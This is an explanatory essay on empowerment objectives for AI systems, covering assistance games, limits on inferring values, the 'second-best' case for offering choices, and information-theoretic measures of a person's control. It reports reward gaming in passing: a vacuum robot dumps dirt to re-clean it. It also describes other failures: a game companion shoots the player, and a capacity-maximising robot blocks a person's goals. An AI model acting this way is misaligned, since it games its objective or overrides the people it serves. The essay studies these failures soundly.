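# Empowerment objectives for AI systems when designers cannot specify what people value

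## The problem of unknown values and the idea of serving people's options

An empowerment objective directs an AI system to preserve or expand people's options or control, instead of pursuing a fixed outcome. Researchers in robotics, reinforcement learning and AI safety have developed such objectives for cases where the designer (whoever decides what the system pursues) cannot say what would be best for the principal (the person the system acts for).

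Suppose a household robot's user will soon want to be in another room, but the robot cannot tell which one. It can guess a room and carry the user there, or it can unlock all the doors. A correct guess gets the user there faster and with less effort, but a wrong guess leaves them in a room they did not want to be in, perhaps behind a locked door. Unlocking the doors helps whichever room the user wants, though the user still has to walk there.

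Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe a nearly identical case with four doors, A to D. The person wants C, but a robot that tries to infer this opens B by mistake. A robot that tries to increase the person's control opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not add to that control, because the person does not fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C. Options here are therefore the distinct places the person can reach, rather than the open doors.

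### States, actions and rewards

Most work on the subject uses the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest numerical score. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot and the user stand and which doors are open. An *action* is anything the robot or the user can do in a state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each available action. A *reward* function assigns numbers to states and actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

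*Discounting* gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its full value, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. A *planning horizon* is the number of steps ahead that the system considers, and it ignores any rewards beyond that. To look ahead, the system needs a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and the actions taken in it, though some methods learn good behaviour without explicitly building one.

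The behavior of an empowerment-based system depends heavily on how many steps ahead it looks. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Christoph Salge, a computer scientist who works on empowerment, describes a video-game companion that he and his colleagues built to protect the player's ability to act. The companion looked only two or three steps ahead. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine without losing any ability to act within those steps, so the companion's objective did not count the loss, and it occasionally shot the player.

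### Why designers cannot write the goal down

The obvious approach, writing a reward function that captures what the principal values, goes wrong even in small tasks. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

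*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for the same resources. In the paper's example, a content-recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation sets each attribute to 5, for a total utility of 20. A recommender that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each. If the other two cannot fall below zero, total utility is then about 14.

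That loss is bearable only because of the floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers the case where the omitted attributes can fall a long way. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the incomplete objective eventually takes the person below any given level of utility, however low. The theorem requires, roughly, that no attribute can go to infinity while the person stays well off. It also applies only to optimisation that is pushed to the limit and never corrected. In the recommender example, utility rises at first and falls later, and the paper shows that a person who can revise the objective along the way may come out ahead. The danger arises when a strong optimiser pursues an incomplete objective that nobody revises.

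People do not share a single list of attributes that a designer could finish. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) reviews results from ethics that appear to show that every formal definition of a good outcome for a population violates some strong moral intuition. Asking people what they value does not settle the matter either, because when a robot serves several people with different wishes, each of them may have a reason to mislead it (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*).

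A person's values can also change over time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition as ways preferences change. A designer can account for learning by aiming at what the person would want once informed, but if the values themselves have changed, someone has to decide which version of the person counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that current methods make this decision implicitly by treating preferences as static. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) observes that researchers often collect moral preferences in a single session, which cannot show whether the answers would hold later.

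Often people have not yet found out what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film recommender whose user is still trying out genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the user is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average gap between what the user gets and what the best choice would have given shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then do well at identifying the best choice by guessing whatever the user chose last. But for any method of inferring how *strongly* the user prefers one thing to another, there is some no-regret learner on whom the method's total error grows in proportion to time, so watching longer does not help.

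An observer can learn more about the user's values if the user errs in one particular way. Suppose the user picks each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated value, the estimates converge on the true values, and the observer knows how noisy the choices are. The observer can then infer the options' relative values from how often the user has chosen each one. What an observer can learn therefore depends on what it assumes about human error.

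Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person values. They model behaviour as the result of a reward function and a "planner", both hidden. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. Suppose the user of the household robot walks to the kitchen every evening. The user might want to be in the kitchen and plan well, want to be anywhere else and plan perversely, or want nothing in particular and just walk there. Observing more evenings would not distinguish these explanations, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two.

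Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the perverse story. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes almost no extra description, so the perverse story is about as simple as the sensible one. The story in which the user wants nothing is simpler than a realistic account of human biases. (Part of the argument is informal, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it.) The designer therefore has to add an assumption about people that does not come from watching them. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Their result is no reason to doubt that someone walking to the kitchen wants to be there.

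### Fixing the goal, inferring it, or leaving it open

Some designers specify a fixed goal anyway. This works very well when the goal is well defined, as in chess, where there is a winner and a loser and designers don't need to know what else the player cares about. Problems arise when the objective is a proxy for something broader.

Others have the system infer the goal. In an assistance game, an AI system shares a person's reward function but does not know it, and learns it from the person's behaviour. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, a parameter $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The person observes $\theta$, while the system starts with only a probability distribution over it.

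Because the person and the robot share the reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. A person with $\theta = 0.49$ very slightly prefers staples and, acting alone, would make two. A robot that began with every $\theta$ equally likely, and expected the person to act as if alone, would conclude that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 0.5, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this person. If the person instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 0.02 less than two staples, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

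*AssistanceZero* (2025) scales assistance games to about $10^{400}$ possible goals in a Minecraft-like building world. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts them to language-model assistants and represents the user's intent in ordinary language. The number of possible goals is therefore a weaker objection to assistance games than it was in 2020, when Du and colleagues gave it as one reason to look for an alternative.

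A harder objection to answer concerns the definition. In the 2016 version, $\theta$ is fixed and known to the person, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still starts from an objective that the human knows and the robot does not. Someone partway through trying out film genres has no settled $\theta$ to teach. Researchers can drop the assumption of a known objective, but they then face limits like those Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved.

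The remaining response is to leave the goal open and serve the principal's options, whatever the goal turns out to be. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives one reason to do so. It treats values as something each person has to discover, and warns that an assistant risks disempowering users if it replaces their value judgements with its own, even with good intentions.

This approach assumes less about the principal, but it still requires some assumptions. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design a robot that forms no beliefs about what people actually want. The robot needs a world model and a model of how people would behave if they had each of many possible goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second model a planner. The design therefore still depends on an assumption about human rationality, even though it doesn't require a guess about the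 person's actual goal. A designer can avoid the planner by measuring only what a person could do in principle, but that measure also counts options the person would never manage to use.

An empowerment objective is also a fixed formula, and a capable system may pursue it hard. If the formula leaves out something the principal cares about, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worry about incomplete objectives applies here too.

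### From a drive for robots to assistance for people

Empowerment was first proposed as a guide for an agent's own behaviour, not as a way of helping others. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a single utility function that would suit any animal or robot, to replace the functions that engineers design case by case. Their companion paper, *Empowerment*, observes that the things creatures seem to seek give them more options. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. The three researchers summed up their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open," and defined empowerment as the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry about what its sensors register afterwards.

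This is an alarming design for a powerful machine. Quanta Magazine remarked that it might sound like a recipe for the runaway systems that worry AI safety thinkers such as Nick Bostrom. Building on proposals from 2014, Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the same formula to the human's actions instead of the robot's. The robot chooses its own actions to maximise the influence of the *human's* actions on what the human perceives. In one of their simulations, a laser beam that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's way. The robot moves into the beam, but has a reason to do so only when the person is close enough to cross.

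Salge and Polani offered this as a substitute for the rules in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbid a robot to harm people, because a robot can calculate a channel capacity but has no agreed way to calculate "harm". Their proposal also includes the robot's own empowerment, as a stand-in for self-preservation, and a term that rewards the robot for staying where the human can influence it. They acknowledged the problem with short horizons. An environmental law restricts what people may do now to prevent damage later, and a robot that looks only a few steps ahead would register the restriction but not the benefit.

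Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training objective in 2020. They dropped the robot's own empowerment and added an estimate of the human's to ordinary requirements such as avoiding collisions. They tested it with people steering a simulated lunar lander, and believed they were the first to make the concept work with human users. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extended it to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, by measuring the influence a person's actual behaviour has instead of the maximum it could have, which earlier work had measured. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied it to programming, where a coding assistant learns to write the predictable stretches of code and leave the design decisions to the programmer. Heitzig and Potham replaced the information-based measure with one based on the range of goals a person could reach,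 and how reliably, and combined the results across a whole population.

### Expanding options and preserving them

The household robot can serve people's options by *preserving* them or by *expanding* them. To preserve them, it must not lock a door that was open or lose the only key. To expand them, it should also open doors that were locked before it arrived.

Preserving options requires a baseline against which to measure losses. A common choice is what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Heitzig and Potham classify much of the earlier safety work as option-preserving, in the form of impact measures, which penalise a system for departing from a baseline. They add that two of the best-known versions count what the *system* could still reach or achieve, rather than what people could. A robot that never moves scores perfectly against an inactive baseline but is useless, so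 designers normally give the system another task and use preservation to limit how it carries out that task.

A robot's whole task can be to expand people's options, which gives it a standing reason to change something else in the house. The literature does not always distinguish expanding options from preserving them. Heitzig and Potham have "preserving" in their title, yet their robot steers towards states where people have more power, as well as away from states where they have less. If a user has locked a cabinet and deliberately given the key to a neighbour, a robot that preserves options leaves the cabinet alone, while one that expands them has a reason to open it.

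## Why offer opportunities when outcomes cannot be chosen well

The main case for an empowerment objective is the second-best argument, which holds that someone who does not know enough to choose the best outcome for others does better to offer them opportunities. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The designer should do whatever has the highest expected value for the principal, given what the designer knows.
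2. The designer does not know which outcome is best for the principal.
3. The designer can put several outcomes within the principal's reach, including the best one, and let the principal choose.
4. The principal is more likely than the designer to pick the best outcome, by a wide enough margin to cover the cost of choosing.
5. Therefore the designer should offer the outcomes instead of imposing one.

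Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. To see what it requires, suppose a person values one of two outcomes, A and B, at 10 and the other at 0. The designer thinks that A is the valued one with probability 0.6. Imposing A is then worth 6 on average, and imposing B is worth 4. If the designer offers both, the person picks rightly with probability $q$ and pays some cost $c$ in time, effort or worry, so the offer is worth $10q - c$. Offering beats imposing when

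$$q > 0.6 + \frac{c}{10}.$$

If choosing doesn't reduce the payoff, offering the choice is better whenever the person is right more than 60% of the time. At exactly 60%, the person knows no more than the designer, so offering gains nothing. If choosing reduces the payoff by 1, the break-even point rises to 70%, and someone who picks correctly 90% of the time gets 8 on average instead of 6. If it reduces the payoff by 4, even a person who is always right only breaks even.

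The cost of offering a choice matters less when the stakes are higher. If the valued outcome were worth 1,000 instead of 10, a cost of 1 would raise the break-even point only from 0.6 to 0.601. If it were worth 2, the same cost would make offering a mistake however well the person chose. A household robot can therefore reasonably pick which cup to bring and leave its owner to pick which city to live in, even if it is equally unsure what the owner prefers in both cases.

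### Two meanings of "second best"

A designer who knew which outcome the person valued could deliver it, for the full 10 and without the burden of choosing. Offering both can never do better. It is second best, meaning the best the designer can do given what they know.

Economists use the phrase differently, following a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. When an ideal requires several conditions to hold at once and at least one is out of reach, satisfying as many of the others as possible can make things worse. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, which is critical of the theory, explains that when an economy violates two or more of the conditions, removing one violation may not help and adding another may even be an improvement. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) restated the lesson as a warning that the effect of any one policy change depends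 on the context.

This can happen in the two-outcome example. Ideally, the person would be free to choose and able to tell A from B. If the person cannot tell them apart and picks at random, offering both is worth at most 5, while imposing A is worth 6. Offering both meets one more of these two conditions than imposing A does, but leaves the person worse off.

Lipsey and Lancaster wrote about taxes and tariffs, but Wiens (2020) argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that their result also bears on which abstract principles to adopt, not only on how to put them into practice. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who summarises Wiens's version, asks whether Lipsey and Lancaster proved that getting as close as possible to an unreachable ideal is not the best option. The example above does not depend on the answer, because a designer who adds options without checking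 whether the person can tell them apart may do harm either way.

### Why the person might choose better

John Stuart Mill gave a classic defence of premise 4 in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that the most ordinary man or woman knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and cares far more about how their life goes. Society has to act on general presumptions, which may be false and which outsiders are likely to misapply to individual cases even when they are true. Suppose the designer's 0.6 comes from a survey in which 60% of people valued A. A designer with only this information will be wrong about four people in ten, however carefully it reasons, while each of those people may know at once which outcome they like.

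Mill also treated a voluntary choice as evidence that what a person chooses is desirable to them, or at least endurable. This is why he would not let people sell themselves into slavery. Staying in a situation is continuing evidence that it suits a person only if they could leave, and a slave cannot. Likewise, if a designer keeps an exit open, people can correct a mistake, and the designer can learn about the mistake when they leave.

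Mill's argument is about what people already know, but the film viewer in the previous section is still trying out genres and does not yet know what to ask for. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied this kind of choice, where a person picks a set of options now and one item from it later. The person prefers flexibility, meaning that they always consider a set at least as good as any of its subsets and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone.

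In the usual form of Kreps's model, the person is unsure which tastes they will have when the time comes to pick. Write $s$ for a possible future state of their tastes, $p(s)$ for its probability, and $u(x,s)$ for how much they would then value item $x$. A set of options $M$ has the value

$$V(M) = \sum_s p(s)\,\max_{x \in M} u(x,s).$$

The formula finds the value of the best item in the set for each possible state, then averages these values over the states. Suppose the person in the two-outcome example will find out tomorrow which outcome they value. Having only A is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. Having both is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 10 = 10$, because the person will take A in the first state and B in the second. The difference of 4 is option value, the value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before choosing. If the person would learn nothing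 by tomorrow, adding B would leave the set's value at 6.

The economist Kenneth Arrow applied the same idea to freedom. Foster (2010) explains in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* that Arrow assigned a probability to each preference a person might turn out to have, and valued a set of options by the expected utility of its best element. If a single preference has probability 1, the options the person would not choose add no value. In Foster's example, a graduate called Jill can become a civil engineer, and being able to teach as well would help her only if she might come to prefer teaching. In *Freedom and Social Choice*, Arrow (2006) still gave this "flexibility" view of freedom mild support, and added observations from history and literature that complicate the high value people tend to place on freedom.

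The "max" in Kreps's formula assumes that the person always picks the best item and loses nothing by choosing ($q = 1$ and $c = 0$ in the example's notation). Foster shows how much the value of a set depends on who makes the final pick. If the pick is random, adding a poor option can lower the set's value. If an enemy picks, the set is worth only as much as its worst element. The pair A and B is worth 10 to a person who chooses well, 5 if a coin decides, and 0 if an enemy does.

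In *The Case for Freedom* (1960), Friedrich Hayek argued that everyone, including the wisest, is ignorant of most of the facts on which their welfare depends, and that "we rarely know which of us knows best." Letting many people try different things therefore uses more knowledge than any one person could gather. This case for liberty does not require any particular person to be a good chooser. Hayek applied it to goals as well as means, since nobody can say what the next generation will find good or beautiful.

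He drew two conclusions that go beyond Mill and Kreps. One is that people who grant freedom only where they already know it will do good will never get its main benefits, which are unforeseen. The other is that a freedom only one person in a million will use may matter more to society than one everybody uses. A designer who accepted this would need an assistant to protect more than the options its user seems likely to take.

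But most of the benefits Hayek described go to other people, who copy the chooser's successes and avoid their mistakes. His argument is therefore much stronger for a society than for one user and one robot. He was also arguing against coercion and monopoly, which is a stronger reason for a robot not to restrict people's options than for it to add new ones.

### When the system predicts people well

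So far the designer has had only a fixed guess of 0.6. Now let the AI system study the person and infer which outcome they value, with accuracy $r$. Imposing the inferred outcome is worth $10r$, so offering both wins only when

$$q > r + \frac{c}{10}.$$

Suppose the right option is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and a person picks the right one with probability 0.9 but loses 1 to the effort of choosing. Offering both options is then worth 8. A system that imposes its guess gets the person 7 if its accuracy is 0.7, and 8 if its accuracy is 0.8. At 0.85 the system is still a worse judge than the person, but imposing its guess is better because it saves them the effort of choosing. The second-best argument therefore weakens as AI systems get better at predicting people, and it fails before they become better judges than the people themselves.

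The system could predict what the person would pick and deliver that, without needing to understand what is good for them. If it predicts the pick correctly 95% of the time, and its misses are random, it delivers the valued outcome with probability 0.86 (0.855 from correctly predicting a right pick, plus 0.005 from mispredicting a wrong one). This is worth 8.6, compared with 8 for letting the person choose.

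A system that only copies choices also copies mistakes, so on these assumptions it can never be right more often than the person. To do better, it has to work out which choices were mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this requires an assumption about how people err. If that assumption is wrong, the system may be much less accurate than it seems in testing, because the easiest thing to check is whether it predicts what people choose.

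Overconfidence can lead a designer to impose an outcome when offering a choice would be better. Suppose the designer believes that $r$ is 0.9 when it is really 0.7. The person picks correctly with probability 0.85, and having to choose lowers their payoff by 1. The designer imposes because they expect a payoff of 9, compared with 7.5 from offering. The person gets 7 on average, which is less than offering would have given them.

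A system that predicts well can also tell the person its prediction. Someone who followed every recommendation would be right with probability $r$, so someone who departs from the advice only for good reason does at least as well. Offering both outcomes with a recommendation is then worse than imposing one by at most the burden of choosing, which a good recommendation may also reduce. Mill approved of giving people advice, even pressing it on those who had not asked for it. This comparison with imposing assumes that the advice informs the person's judgement without changing what they want, which may not be true of advice from a persuasive system.

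Hayek accepted that his argument depended on ignorance. He thought there would be "little case for liberty" if people were omniscient and could know their future wants as well as their present ones. A reply on the economics site Econlib (2017) argued that he badly overstated this, and that a strong case for freedom would remain even if everyone knew all their future wants and how they would use their freedom. One reason to agree is that a person in power may know what somebody wants and still be unwilling to supply it. The second-best argument leaves out this problem because its first premise is that the designer acts for the principal's benefit.

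Another reason is that people may mind being overruled, or may be wronged by it, whatever the outcome. Mill thought that letting others constrain a person for their own good is far worse than the errors that person makes against advice. If being constrained makes the person worse off by $k$, imposing is worth $10r - k$. With $k = 2$ and $c = 1$, someone who picks rightly 95% of the time gets 8.5 from choosing, but would get 8 from an infallible system imposing the right outcome. Offering would then be best even for a designer who knew everything, so the argument is no longer a second-best one.

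### The paternalist's objection

A paternalist, who restricts people's choices for their own good, can accept everything in the example and still deny that $q$ is high. People gamble away their savings, drink too much and put off seeing the doctor, and a designer with ordinary knowledge of the world can foresee that these choices will go badly.

Mill himself presented a strong version of the paternalist objection. Society protects children from themselves, so the paternalist argues that it should also protect adults who are equally unable to govern themselves. The paternalist adds that this would not suppress worthwhile experiments in living, because people have tried the vices in question since the beginning of the world and experience has condemned them.

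Mill replied that society has each person's whole childhood in which to teach them sense, so it has itself to blame if many grow up without it. That may be a fair complaint about society, but it does not help an adult who is about to choose badly. He also argued that coercion backfires with people of independent character, who make a point of doing the opposite, and he cited the coarseness that became fashionable under Charles II after the strictness of the Puritans. People might react in the same way to a robot that hides the wine.

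Mill thought his strongest reply was that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place, because people tend to mistake their own tastes for other people's good. He pointed to the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power, and to contemporary laws banning alcohol in nearly half of the United States. In the example, this reply concerns $r$ and doesn't depend on $q$, since a person may choose badly and still choose better than the censor would.

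Mill's claim is about the censors he knew, and it may not hold for every AI system. A system that has watched one person for years does not have to rely on general assumptions about people. Still, its designers chose which results it treats as good, and their own tastes may have influenced that choice.

Mill allowed force in some cases. If someone is about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn them, an onlooker may forcibly turn them back. He argued that this does not really infringe their liberty, because they do not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the onlooker should warn them and then let them cross, since nobody else can judge whether their reason for crossing is worth the risk. He made exceptions to this rule for children, the delirious, and anyone too agitated or absorbed to think. He thought the law could require a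 warning label on poison, because no buyer can want to be unaware that it is poisonous.

In both cases the person has a settled aim but lacks a fact. Telling them the fact raises $q$ and leaves the decision with them, so force is needed only when there is no time to speak. An assistant that follows Mill would override its user to serve an aim the user plainly has, but not to replace one of the user's aims with a better one.

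More serious mistakes do not strengthen the paternalist's case in this example. Suppose the wrong outcome is worth −90 instead of 0. Imposing A is now worth −30 on average, and offering both is better whenever $q > 0.6 + c/100$. Higher stakes make it more important that the better judge decides, and they make the burden of choosing, $c$, matter less, but they do not show that the designer is the better judge. Knowledge about a particular outcome, for example that B is the collapsing bridge, would favour the designer. The designer could then remove that option and leave the rest of the choice to the person.

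Modern paternalists often prefer to make a bad option harder to reach instead of removing it. Mill wrote that a tax whose only purpose is to make alcohol harder to get differs from a ban only in degree, and that it is a ban for those who cannot afford the higher price. Similarly, burying an option five menus deep in an assistant differs only in degree from removing it, and for users who cannot find the option, it is removed.

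### People without stable preferences

The argument so far assumes that one of the two outcomes is worth 10 to the person, but perhaps neither is. The person might choose whichever outcome is listed first, with no underlying preference for the order to distort. Then neither the person nor the system can be right about which outcome the person values, and comparing $q$ with $r$ is meaningless.

In *The Opportunity Criterion*, the economist Robert Sugden (2004) proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give each person, without assuming that the person's preferences are coherent. He modelled an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who are not rational, and showed that in equilibrium it satisfies this criterion. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to the economist Christian Schubert, he described the standard as the opportunity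 to satisfy whatever preferences one wants to act on at each moment of choice. Richard Godden, reviewing Sugden's later book *The Community of Advantage*, quotes its central claim that more opportunity for each citizen is better than less from that citizen's own point of view.

Sugden does not treat opportunity as a substitute for delivering the right outcome. He compares the consumer to a sovereign, who expresses a will that others carry out rather than reporting a preference for an observer to weigh. He also asks people to regard the preferences they will act on in future as their own, even if they do not yet know what those will be or would now like them to be different.

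Schubert objected that people often want to limit their future choices, either because too many options overwhelm them or because they expect to give in to temptation. The worry about too many options is a claim that $c$ grows with the size of the set. The best-known evidence for it is an experiment in which shoppers bought jam less often after seeing 24 kinds on display than after seeing 6. Sugden answered that later research had not replicated the result, and that it is hard to reconcile with the success of Walmart and Amazon. The failed replication is the better answer, because shoppers may go to Walmart for the prices and put up with the large selection.

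Temptation is harder for Sugden to account for. In Kreps's formula, an extra option never lowers the value of a set, so the formula cannot represent someone who would rather not have cigarettes in the house. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the model so that a person can sometimes prefer commitment. Sugden's formal analysis gives no value to an opportunity to restrict one's later opportunities. He accepts that some people want outside help against harmful and addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for them, but he regards such cases as exceptional. *Taking psychology seriously* calls his proposal a step in the right direction that still takes too little from psychology.

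Sugden wrote the criterion for public policy, where the state has to decide whether to enforce a restriction that someone once asked for. A household assistant faces a smaller version of that decision when its user says "don't let me have this later" and then, later, asks for it. Sugden's responsible agent would never have made the first request, and under his criterion, the assistant should grant the second. But the user who locked a cabinet and gave the key to a neighbour was trying to keep such a later request from being granted.

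## How a person's control is measured

An assistant meant to protect or widen someone's options needs a number that rises when that person has more options. Kreps's formula gives such a number, but it requires a value for every item under every taste the person might have, and the designer does not have those values. Researchers have therefore built measures that leave out values and use what a person can do, what would result, and in some cases how the person tends to behave.

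A lift with four buttons is enough to compare the measures. A person presses one button, and each button leads to a different room.

### Entropy and mutual information

Several of the measures come from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its basic quantity, *entropy*, measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

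$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the person is equally likely to end up in any of the four rooms, the entropy is 2 bits, and an observer could identify the room with two yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities. If the person always goes to the same room, the entropy is zero. If they go to one room 90% of the time and to the other three equally often, the entropy is about 0.63 bits, because an observer could usually guess the room.

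*Conditional entropy*, $H(S \mid A)$, is the average uncertainty about $S$ that remains for someone who knows $A$. *Mutual information* is the uncertainty that knowing $A$ removes:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

Let $A$ be the button pressed and $S$ the room reached. If the buttons work, the button determines the room, so pressing all four equally often gives 2 bits of mutual information between $A$ and $S$. If the lift ignores the buttons and picks a room at random, the room still has 2 bits of entropy, but knowing the button removes none of it, so the mutual information is zero.

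Now suppose each button works 80% of the time and otherwise sends the person to one of the other three rooms at random. Knowing which button was pressed then leaves 1.04 bits of uncertainty about the room, so the mutual information falls from 2 bits to 0.96 bits. The 20% failure rate removes more than half of the information because an observer who knows which button was pressed cannot tell whether it worked.

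### Channel-capacity empowerment

Mutual information depends on how often the person presses each button. Channel-capacity empowerment removes that dependence by taking the highest value that any pattern of pressing could produce. For a person in state $s$, with $S'$ as the state that follows, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

Engineers use the same formula to calculate the most information a noisy line can carry reliably. Here, a person's actions are the signal sent, and later states of the world are the signal received. The formula uses the available actions and the probability of each later state after each action to give a number of bits for the current state.

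The four-button lift has a capacity of 2 bits. If two buttons lead to the same room, the capacity is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The person would reach this capacity by pressing each of the duplicate buttons half as often as each of the other two. When each action has only one possible outcome, capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes, so doubling the number of reachable rooms adds one bit.

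The formula scores a state using the best pattern of pressing, whether or not the person ever behaves that way. To look several steps ahead, researchers replace the single action with a sequence. They usually assume that the person chooses the whole sequence in advance, though some versions let each action depend on what has happened so far.

Someone also has to decide which features of the later state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this decision as a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. If the sensor records only the floor, and the four rooms are on three floors, the capacity is 1.58 bits rather than 2.

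Capacity has no term for goals, and this can seriously mislead an assistant. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. A robot assistant can either clear the way to the goals or block it and give the person a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal.

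With the board, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which makes $8 \times 8 \times 8 = 512$ possible histories and a capacity of 9 bits. With the way to the goals clear, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 histories and a capacity of 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises capacity therefore gives the person the board and leaves every goal out of reach. Adding more switches or more steps widens the gap between the two capacities without limit.

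The board is an artificial example of a common problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. A detailed world model contains many things that a person could influence but has no wish to. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) therefore uses capacity only as a sanity check, because the number of bits lost doesn't measure what the person can still achieve by their own standards.

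Capacity also takes a lot of computation to calculate. When outcomes are certain, a program can count them. When they are uncertain, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes it for cases where the probabilities of all outcomes are known. The algorithm first gives every action the same probability. It then calculates how far each action's outcomes differ from the average outcome, shifts probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most, and repeats until the result stops changing significantly.

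The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. In the maze that Klyubin and colleagues first used to illustrate the measure, an agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. That gives $5^n$ sequences of $n$ steps, which is 3,125 for five steps and almost ten million for ten. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard method as unsuitable for a robot that has to compute empowerment while it operates, and proposes a faster one.

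### Effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces the best possible pattern of behaviour with the person's actual one. At time $t$, the measure takes the mutual information between the person's action $a_t$ and a later state $s^+$. The delay before $s^+$ is random: it is $k$ steps with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$, which for $\gamma = 0.9$ gives an average of ten steps. Effective empowerment is the discounted sum of these quantities:

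$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways events could unfold. The discount factor sets both how far ahead the influence of each action counts and how much the person's later actions count compared with the current one. Because the sum includes later actions, a robot has a reason to fetch a key now if the person will use it twenty steps later.

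Suppose the person makes one trip in the lift, stays in the room, and presses one button 90% of the time and the others equally often. Effective empowerment is then 0.63 bits, although the capacity is still 2 bits.

Measuring control from a person's actual behaviour has a clear advantage in the case of the useless switches. A person who ignores the board conveys no information through it, so an assistant gains nothing by providing it. If nothing blocks the way to the four goals, and the person is equally likely to have each goal and goes straight to it, their actions carry 2 bits.

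The disadvantage is that a habit looks the same as a lack of options. Someone who always presses the same button scores zero, as they would if the other three buttons were broken. People also have options they rarely use but would badly miss, such as a fire exit. An assistant trained on everyday behaviour could let someone block the exit without lowering its score.

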